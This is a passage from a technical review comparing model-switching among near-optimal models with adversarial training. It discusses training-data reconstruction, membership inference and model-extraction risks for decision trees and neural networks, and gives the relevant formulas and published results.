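2. For every tree, require that the right number of rows of each class reach each leaf.
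3. Require each row's features to match the answers on its path through every tree.
4. Run a constraint solver, a program that searches for values meeting all the conditions at once.

Ferry and colleagues score a reconstruction by pairing each reconstructed row with an original row so that the total difference is as small as possible. The reconstruction error is the share of yes-or-no features that differ between paired rows. Random guessing gets an error of only about 0.21 on COMPAS, so an error of 0.20 there would mean the trees had revealed almost nothing.

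Ferry and colleagues trained random forests on 100 rows from each of three datasets. When every tree used all the rows and had no depth limit, an attacker could perfectly reconstruct the training data from the largest forests. With 100 trees, the attacker's solver took less than four minutes on average. Bootstrapping gave partial protection, because the attacker also had to guess how often each row occurred in each tree's sample. This is another reason to use bootstrapping when building a pool.

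Hsu and colleagues applied DRAFT to near-optimal trees, all trained on the same 100 rows. For each of six tabular datasets, they computed between about 6,400 and 29,400 trees and gave the attack up to 200 of them. They repeated this with five different samples of rows.

Trees chosen by the farthest rule were more varied than those chosen by the closest rule and revealed more training data, with a lower reconstruction error on every dataset. Evenly spaced trees revealed still more, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to their wider coverage of the Rashomon set. Randomly chosen trees revealed about as much as evenly spaced ones, so an organisation that publishes trees without deliberately selecting them can expect a similar amount of leakage.

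The tree with the fewest leaves revealed less about the training data than the tree with the most, as Theorem 4.1 suggests. But as Hsu and colleagues added more trees of each kind, the sparse trees together came to reveal more than the large ones. The researchers suggest that sparse trees may differ more in structure, while large trees may repeat much of the same information.

The danger is probably smaller for large datasets than these experiments suggest. A tree with 20 leaves trained on 100 people has about five people in each leaf, but one trained on 50,000 has about 2,500, and a count that large reveals little about any one person. Ferry and colleagues reconstructed considerably larger datasets with very small errors, but their trees could be much deeper than a typical near-optimal tree.

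Removing the counts before publication is an easy precaution, but auditors often need them, and so do forests that average the class proportions in their leaves. Ferry and colleagues leave attacks that work without the counts to future work.

Another option is to add noise to the counts. Differential privacy, the standard way of doing this, sets a limit, called the privacy budget, on how much one person's record can change the probability of any published result. A smaller budget requires more noise. If all trees use the same rows, the budget is split among them, so each additional tree makes every count noisier.

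*Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) adapted DRAFT to such noise. On COMPAS, with a total privacy budget of 5 and trees of depth 5, the reconstruction error was 0.18 for one tree, 0.07 for ten and 0.25 for 30. Up to about ten trees, the information from additional trees outweighed the extra noise. Forests that gave the attacker no advantage usually predicted no better than always picking the more common class, although a few of the smallest and largest forests did better.

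### Whether one person's record was used

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance if everyone in the data was a psychiatric patient. A model can reveal much about a population without revealing whose records it was trained on, so the distributional leakage in Theorem 5.6 does not imply a membership risk.

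Hsu and colleagues argue that a large dataset limits the risk, because replacing one record hardly changes the Rashomon set. By their Theorem 5.5, replacing one of 10,000 records widens the necessary tolerance by only 0.0002, but replacing one of 100 widens it by 0.02, which is as large as the whole tolerance in the reconstruction experiments. The argument also does not guarantee any individual's privacy, because a tree might qualify only if one person's record is present, and publishing that tree would reveal the record's presence. A single record can also change the leaf counts even when the trees stay the same.

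Hsu and colleagues also tested membership inference on pools of small neural networks trained on the iris, seeds and wine datasets. The attack guesses that a row was in the training data if the models' loss on it is low, since networks often fit their training rows better than new ones. The attack was sometimes, but not always, more accurate on larger pools.

*From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best possible attacker never does worse with more models, because that attacker can ignore a model that does not help. A simple attack that combines all the losses may still become less accurate as models are added.

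Huang and colleagues also measured how leakage grew with the number of models, using an attack that relied only on the models' answers to queries. They scored the attack by the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, where 0.5 is guessing. The score rose from 0.656 with three models to 0.782 with six. The models performed different tasks, such as estimating age or gender, on the same photographs of faces, so they probably differed more than near-optimal models for a single task would.

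They also derived how much the models amplify each other's leakage. If k models leak equally and every pair's leakage has correlation ρ, the amplification is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Ten models give an amplification of 10 if ρ is zero, but only 1.8 if ρ is 0.5 and 1.1 if ρ is 0.9. If the models are similar, adding more of them therefore soon reveals little more to the attacker, just as it makes the whole pool only slightly harder to fool.

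The ten animal-recognition models with a shared backbone are probably an example of this. Hsu and colleagues did not test what these models leak, because they expected the choice of models to make little difference. Switching among them also recovered only a third of the lost accuracy.

### Limiting the number of models

Hsu and colleagues found that larger groups of evenly spaced trees contained better fallbacks but also allowed more accurate reconstruction of the training data. Each percentage-point drop in reconstruction error came with a gain in adversarial accuracy of about two points on COMPAS and about one point on FICO.

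They propose a rule for deciding how many models to use. It calculates two limits and takes the smaller:

- The privacy limit is the largest number of models for which the reconstruction error stays within 35% of a baseline for that dataset. If the baseline is 0.20, the error must be at least 0.13.
- The point of diminishing returns is where the curve of adversarial accuracy against reconstruction error bends most sharply. Beyond it, further models add little robustness for the privacy they cost.

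| Dataset | Privacy limit | Diminishing returns | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 120 | 12 | 12 |
| COMPAS | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| FICO | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The rows of the Diabetes dataset are hard to reconstruct, so 120 trees would stay within the privacy limit, but more than 12 would add little robustness. On COMPAS, the number of trees reaches the privacy limit before robustness levels off, although the same loss of privacy brings more robustness there than on FICO.

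The 35% tolerance is illustrative, and Hsu and colleagues expect each organisation to choose its own. They argue that the limit preserves plausible deniability, meaning nobody could be sure a reconstructed record was real. A limit on average error cannot ensure this. With a baseline of 0.20, an attacker could recover 35% of the rows perfectly, do no better than the baseline on the rest, and still have an average error of 0.13. An organisation should also check how many rows an attacker could recover exactly.

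The numbers in the table come from trees trained on 100 rows, so they are not recommendations for the full datasets. They are also based on the assumptions that the attacker sees every tree in full, including the counts, and that the defender finds the best fallback in each group, which requires labelled attacks.

### Stored, published and queried models

The rule is best understood as a limit on how many models outsiders see, which may be far fewer than the organisation stores. A fallback kept on an internal server reveals nothing unless someone breaks in or leaks it. Hsu and colleagues recommend keeping a diverse set internally and limiting what leaves the organisation. A lender could, for example, store 100 trees and show regulators two.

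If the public can only query a model, an attacker must first reconstruct it from its answers, which is called model extraction. This is easier if the system explains its decisions. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different outcome, such as an income £2,000 higher. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents an attack that uses optimal counterfactual explanations to build an exact functional copy of a decision tree or tree ensemble. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) studies similar attacks on linear models. A lender that tells rejected applicants exactly what to change may therefore be disclosing its model.

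A functional copy gives the same predictions as the original but does not include the leaf counts, so DRAFT cannot use it directly. An interface that returns probabilities reveals some information about those counts. If a tree gives a 75% chance of repayment, the attacker may infer that three-quarters of the training rows in that leaf repaid, but not whether there were four rows or 400. An interface that returns only "approve" or "reject" is safer.

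Voting hides individual models better than switching does. *TrEEStealer* (2026) notes that attacks based on predictions cannot recover an ensemble's individual trees, because the attacker sees only the combined answer. Its own attack recovers them by observing which branches the program takes inside protected hardware. With switching, one tree answers at a time, so an attacker can extract each in turn.

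However, combining answers does not always protect the training data. *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* (2024) reports that membership risk fell as more prompted language models contributed to a combined answer, because each one had less influence on it. *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (2021) describes a trade-off between accuracy and privacy when the combined networks all learned from the same data. Averaging those networks does not dilute a record's influence, because the record affected every one of them. Most pools of near-optimal models are closer to this second case.

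### What each switch adds

Each time a defender switches to a stored model, outsiders can query one more model, so after three switches they have had access to four. If they could extract each model completely, including its leaf counts, the limits in the table would allow 11 switches on Diabetes, three on FICO and one on COMPAS. Query access normally reveals less, so the defender can usually switch more times.

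Switching within a fixed pool at least adds no new people to the training data. Rebuilding the pool with recent records creates a further risk, because an attacker can compare the models from before and after. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) proves, for the simple case of published averages, that seeing the whole sequence gives a stronger test of whether a record was included than seeing only the last average. All the extra evidence comes from the averages just before and just after the record was added.

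For example, if the average income of 100 customers is £30,000 and the average after one more joins is £30,200, the new customer earns £50,200. Models are harder to compare than averages, but Michel and colleagues found a similar advantage for attacks on trained models. *Timing is Everything* (2026) describes earlier work by Jagielski and colleagues that also tried to infer which update added a record to the data. Adding new records in large batches reduces the risk, because comparing the averages then reveals only the average of the batch.

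## Comparison with adversarial training

A defender can use adversarial training to try to make a single model hard to fool, instead of keeping a pool of models. The defender attacks the model throughout training and trains it to classify the altered inputs correctly.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ (theta) that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

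min_θ (1/n) Σ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ η} loss(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ).

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the usual method approximates it with PGD. For each batch of training inputs, the procedure is:

1. Start from the original inputs, often with a little random noise.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each input, and move the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change exceeds η, shrink it to fit. Repeat this K times.
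3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered inputs and the original labels, and adjust the weights to lower the loss.
4. Move to the next batch and build new adversarial examples against the adjusted weights.

Computing each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ordinary training needs one such pair per batch. An attack with K steps adds K more pairs, so adversarial training takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation, or 11 times with the common choice of ten steps.

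Single-step attacks only about double the computation needed for training, but they are less dependable than multi-step attacks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares a single-step method, N-FGSM, with ten-step training on CIFAR-100. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, their adversarial accuracies were similar, at 22.7% and 23.8%. At 32/255, accuracy fell to 0% with N-FGSM and 4.1% with ten-step training.

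For a linear model with an L2 budget, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The worst change lowers every margin by η‖w‖, so adversarial training minimises the average of

φ(yᵢ wᵀxᵢ − η‖w‖).

Theorem 5.1 gives a fallback's loss after an attack on another model. It has the same form, except that η‖w‖ is multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two models. Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks on itself, where the cosine is 1, whereas switching depends on finding a fallback for which the cosine is small.

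The two aims can conflict. In the earlier example with two redundant features, adversarial training would favour model C, which uses both features and so leaves no independent feature for a fallback model to use.

### Hardening decision trees

A decision tree has no useful gradient, so robust tree training changes how the algorithm chooses each split. A small perturbation can push an input near a threshold across it, so a robust splitting rule counts such inputs as potential errors.

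Suppose the attack budget is 0.1. A split on income misclassifies 10% of rows, and another 30% are on the correct side but within 0.1 of the threshold, so an attacker could raise the error to 40%. A split on card use misclassifies 15%, but only another 5% are within 0.1 of its threshold, so its worst error is 20%. Ordinary training chooses the split on income, and robust training chooses the split on card use.

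*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared several methods on six datasets, including Adult, German credit data and a fraud dataset. Some methods used robust splitting rules, others adapted boosting so that each new tree improves the robustness of the whole ensemble, and a simple baseline added random noise to the training data. Random forests with either of two fast robust splitting rules, one of them GROOT, gave the best combination of accuracy, adversarial accuracy and training time.

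Trees have an important advantage over large neural networks because a solver can determine exactly whether any change within the budget would fool the trees. But this verification becomes much slower as trees get deeper and more numerous. Gerlach and colleagues allowed 48 hours on one processor core for training, tuning and verification, and some methods did not finish on the larger datasets, even though these were limited to 10,000 rows. Methods that trained good models quickly tended to produce models that were slow to verify.

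Distance from a threshold does not help when the features are yes-or-no answers, because a single flip always crosses the threshold. A robust tree then has to use features that the attacker cannot alter, or have its splits arranged so that one flip cannot change the prediction.

### Current results on images

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores hardened image classifiers with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models listed there. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 was a MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025) reports almost the same adversarial accuracy and better clean accuracy with a vision transformer, ViT-L/2. All adversarial accuracies in the table were measured with AutoAttack.

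| Dataset and attack budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | ViT-L/2 | 97.0% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 82.5% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | Average of 30 models | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The best CIFAR-10 models therefore classify about three-quarters of images correctly even when an attacker has full knowledge of them. An ordinary network would usually get almost none right. Accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten.

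These scores depend on large amounts of data and computing power. Wu and colleagues trained on 50 million artificial images from a generative model as well as the originals. When they trained a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, only on the original images, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With 90% artificial images, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. They trained ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs, or passes through the data. If an epoch is 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, training took about 43 hours on a large cluster of specialised chips.

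Smaller networks do considerably worse. In *Robust Alignment* (2026), a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with SOVR, a 2023 method, had 81.9% clean accuracy and 49.4% adversarial accuracy. A lender with a few thousand records and no good source of artificial ones is unlikely to get gains like those of the leading image models.

### Losses on ordinary inputs and other attacks

Hardened models are usually less accurate on unaltered inputs. Bunzel compared each hardened model with an ordinary one, which had the same architecture in about half of the comparisons and a similar one in the rest. The average loss in clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget, 3.5 points with the L2 budget, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. When only models with the same architecture were compared, the CIFAR-100 loss was 14.0 points and the others changed little.

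The loss of accuracy is smaller for the best models. The most accurate ordinary CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel found gets 99.5% of images right, which is 5.9 points more than the MeanSparse model and 3.7 points more than ViT-L/2.

Even a small loss of clean accuracy matters if attacks are rare. The condition for a switch to reduce total errors also applies to hardening. Suppose the ordinary model is right on 99.5% of clean images and no attacked ones. ViT-L/2 then makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 4.8% of inputs, and the threshold for the MeanSparse model is about 7.3%. Hardening is worthwhile at lower attack rates if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake, as it often does in fraud or malware detection.

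The defender must also choose an attack budget and norm before training, and the real attacker may use different ones. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the worst-case gap across norms averaged 23.5 percentage points for ten hardened CIFAR-10 models. A good score in one norm can therefore greatly overstate a model's resistance to attacks in another. It can also overstate resistance to attacks that no norm describes well, such as slightly bending an image or shifting its colours.

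### Why the published scores are not comparable

Hsu and colleagues did not compare switching with adversarial training. The evaluation of Morphence-2.0 compared a pool of models with an adversarially trained model, but the attacker probably had better access to the adversarially trained model than to the pool.

Published accuracies don't allow a fair comparison between switching and adversarial training, because tests of adversarially trained models normally use white-box attacks, while tests of switching mostly measure whether an attack on the original model also fools the fallback. A fallback that ignores every feature the attacker altered keeps its full accuracy in such a transfer test, though a direct attack of the same size might reduce it to zero.

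The animal-recognition models averaged 62% on images altered to fool another of the models and 44% on images altered to fool the model being tested. Even the 44% is not comparable with the 75% on CIFAR-10, because the images, the models and the strength of the attack all differ.

A fair comparison would expose both defences to the same attacker and measure accuracy over time. Suppose attackers fool the deployed model for D days before the defender switches. They then resubmit their old examples for T days while they work out how to fool the fallback. If accuracy on attacked inputs is w under a direct attack and t under a transferred one, the average over the whole cycle is

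(Dw + Tt) / (D + T).

Let r be the adversarial accuracy of a hardened model, which stays the same throughout. If r lies between w and t, switching does better only when

T/D > (r − w) / (t − r).

Suppose the accuracies are 15% for w, 65% for t and 50% for r. Switching then does better than adversarial training only if attackers take more than 2.3 times as long to adapt as the defender takes to switch. That is at least a week if a lender switches after three days, and 14 months if it waits six months for borrowers to default. If t is below r, switching does worse however slowly attackers adapt.

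### Finding one robust tree in the Rashomon set

The closest evidence comes from *The Rashomon Set Has It All* (Hsu, Cao, Semenova and Zhong, NeurIPS 2025), which examined whether searching the Rashomon set could yield a fair, stable, robust or private decision tree without a training method designed for that purpose. Across seven measures on high-stakes tabular datasets, the set almost always contained trees that matched or outperformed those from leading specialised methods.

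If this holds for robustness, a defender who has already listed the near-optimal trees may not need robust tree training. The defender can attack each stored tree and deploy the most resistant one. If the expected attack changes, the defender can search the same set again, whereas robust training would have to start again with a new budget.

Searching for a robust tree is a different defence from switching. A robust tree withstands direct attacks, so it protects from the first attack onward and needs no detector. Switching can work even when every tree is fragile, as long as the trees fail on different inputs. Finding a robust tree is therefore not evidence that attacks transfer poorly between trees, or vice versa.

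The result can be consistent with the earlier finding that nearly every near-optimal tree is fragile under direct attack, because a tree can match a specialised method without high adversarial accuracy. If robust training also produces shallow trees that are fragile under some attack, a fragile tree from the Rashomon set can match them. The conclusion also depends on the attack, since a tree may resist small changes to income but fail when an attacker can flip any yes-or-no answer.

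The best tree may also differ across the seven measures. Hsu and colleagues note that the 2025 paper evaluated each property separately, so the most robust tree may not be fair or stable.

### The two defences side by side

The table compares adversarial training of one model with switching after the defender detects an attack.

| | Adversarial training | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may know | Everything about the model | The deployed model, but not the fallback |
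| First attack | Often fails | Usually succeeds until the defender notices it |
| Later attacks | The model resists about as well as before | Old examples may fail, but new ones can target the fallback |
| Clean accuracy | Usually lower, often by several points | Within the chosen tolerance, typically 1–3 points |
| Computing cost before an attack | About K + 1 times ordinary training for a network | Often seconds or minutes for shallow trees, or one training run per network |
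| Computing cost after an attack | None, unless the defender retrains | Little, because the fallback is already trained |
| New types of attack | Resistance is often weak | Depends on whether a fallback happens to resist |
| Privacy | One model, which may reveal more than an ordinary one | Each model that outsiders can use may reveal more |
| Guarantees | Exact checks for small tree models, usually only test results for large networks | None against an attacker who knows the fallback |

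The computation needed before an attack depends heavily on the type of model. For neural networks, ten-step adversarial training takes about as much compute as training 11 ordinary networks separately, so a defender could train either one hardened network or a pool of 11. The case for switching is much clearer for shallow trees, because the algorithm of Heile and colleagues often lists nearly all the near-optimal ones in under a minute. After an attack, the main resource needed for switching is usually staff time to label inputs and test the fallback.

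Neither defence reliably handles a new type of attack. An adversarially trained model has learned to resist the perturbations used in its training, while a pool of near-optimal models provides several fallbacks, any of which might resist the new attack. Switching therefore has an advantage when the defender cannot predict the attack but can recognise it and test the fallbacks quickly.

Adversarial training can increase privacy risk, as releasing a pool of models can. Hsu and colleagues cite three papers that found this, the earliest by Song, Shokri and Mittal in 2019. A likely reason is that adversarial training makes a model fit a small region around each training row, not just the row itself. The model may then behave more distinctively on its training data, which makes membership inference easier. Hsu and colleagues also cite a proof that the gap between a model's performance on training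 data and on new data limits the attacker's advantage. The literature has no common scale for comparing the extra leakage from adversarial training with that from releasing another fallback model.

Adversarial accuracy measured with AutoAttack can overstate a large network's robustness but not understate it, because a better attack might fool the model on images where AutoAttack failed. A defender who can verify a tree exactly does not have this problem, although the result still applies only to changes within the stated budget.

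### Retraining when a new attack appears

A defender can also update a hardened model after discovering an attack. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied a defender who deploys a hardened model and fine-tunes it after learning of each new attack. Their setup includes a grace period for the update, during which the model may be less robust to the new attack.

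A simple update can make the model forget how to resist earlier attacks. To limit this, Dai and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective, both at the start and during updates. The penalty is

λ × the average over inputs of max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂,

where h(x) is the list of scores that the network gives to the classes before converting them to probabilities. The maximum is over all altered inputs x′ that the attack allows, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore discourages any attack from moving the scores far, even when the prediction stays correct.

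Their reason for this penalty is a limit on how much a model's losses can differ between two attacks. Let d₁ and d₂ be the average distances by which the two attacks can move the scores at most, and let M be the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the scores move. For a bounded loss, the gap between the losses under the two attacks is, with high probability, at most

M(d₁ + d₂) + D,

where D is here an allowance for having only a finite sample. Neither attack can raise the loss above its clean value by more than M times the distance it moves the scores, which is why the limit depends on both distances. If M is 1 and the distances are 0.10 and 0.15, the losses differ by at most 0.25 plus the allowance. Reducing either distance tightens the limit, so the penalty can help even before the defender knows about the second attack.

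Dai and colleagues tested sequences of four attacks, including ones that bend images or change their colours, on three image datasets. They measured union accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the model withstands every known attack on it. Adding the penalty improved union accuracy by 5.48% across an L2 attack, a bending attack and a colour attack. In separate tests of fine-tuning, it helped by up to 7.85%.

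The initial training took 100 epochs, but each update took only ten. The computation an update needs also depends on how the defender uses the earlier attacks. Training on the worst of four known attacks, with ten steps each, takes about 41 forward-backward passes per batch, while choosing one attack at random for each batch takes about 11. One version of the random choice picks attacks in proportion to how often they currently fool the model, so an attack with a 40% error rate is used twice as often as one with 20%.

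Retraining can produce a model that resists the new attack, which switching does not guarantee. But to retrain, the defender must understand the attack well enough to generate new examples of it. Switching requires only a fallback model that makes different errors, and it can take effect immediately. A defender could therefore use a fallback while retraining the original model, then switch back when it is ready.

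### Combining hardened and ordinary models

A defender can combine the two approaches by including adversarially trained models in the pool. If every model is trained this way, an attacker who targets the fallback still faces a robust model. The drawbacks are that every model takes more compute to train and that attacks transfer relatively well between adversarially trained models.

A mixed pool may offer a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The defender deploys an accurate ordinary model and keeps an adversarially trained one as a fallback. Honest users get the ordinary model's higher clean accuracy until an attack begins. After the switch, the old adversarial examples will probably fail, since simple attacks on an ordinary network rarely fooled an adversarially trained one in earlier tests. The attacker also cannot easily fool the fallback with new examples. This does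 not prevent the first attack, and the fallback may change many decisions on ordinary inputs because its clean accuracy is lower.

Another way to combine them is to use both models at once. MixedNUTS, one of the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel analysed, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Its clean accuracy was 4.3 points below that of the best ordinary model, the smallest drop among the 98 models with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Unlike switching, it needs no detector, but it must run both classifiers on each input.

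### When each defence is preferable

Adversarial training is the better choice when a single successful attack could do serious harm, or when the defender would learn of it too late. Malware detection is an example, because one malicious file can compromise a network before anyone notices. Adversarial training also suits public models, because it does not depend on secrecy. It is a good fit for image tasks too, if there is plenty of data and the attack budget is realistic.

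Switching is more attractive when attacks are rare, errors are reversible and the defender can detect an attack much faster than the attacker can adapt. It especially suits organisations that need small, readable models, because they can easily build a varied pool of them. A lender that verifies income within days might meet these conditions, but one that discovers false statements only when borrowers default probably would not. Before relying on switching, either lender should check whether its Rashomon set already contains a tree that resists direct attacks.

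Retraining is worthwhile when a new attack is likely to continue and the defender can reproduce it. If the defender cannot keep using the vulnerable model in the meantime, they can switch to a stored fallback model until retraining is finished.
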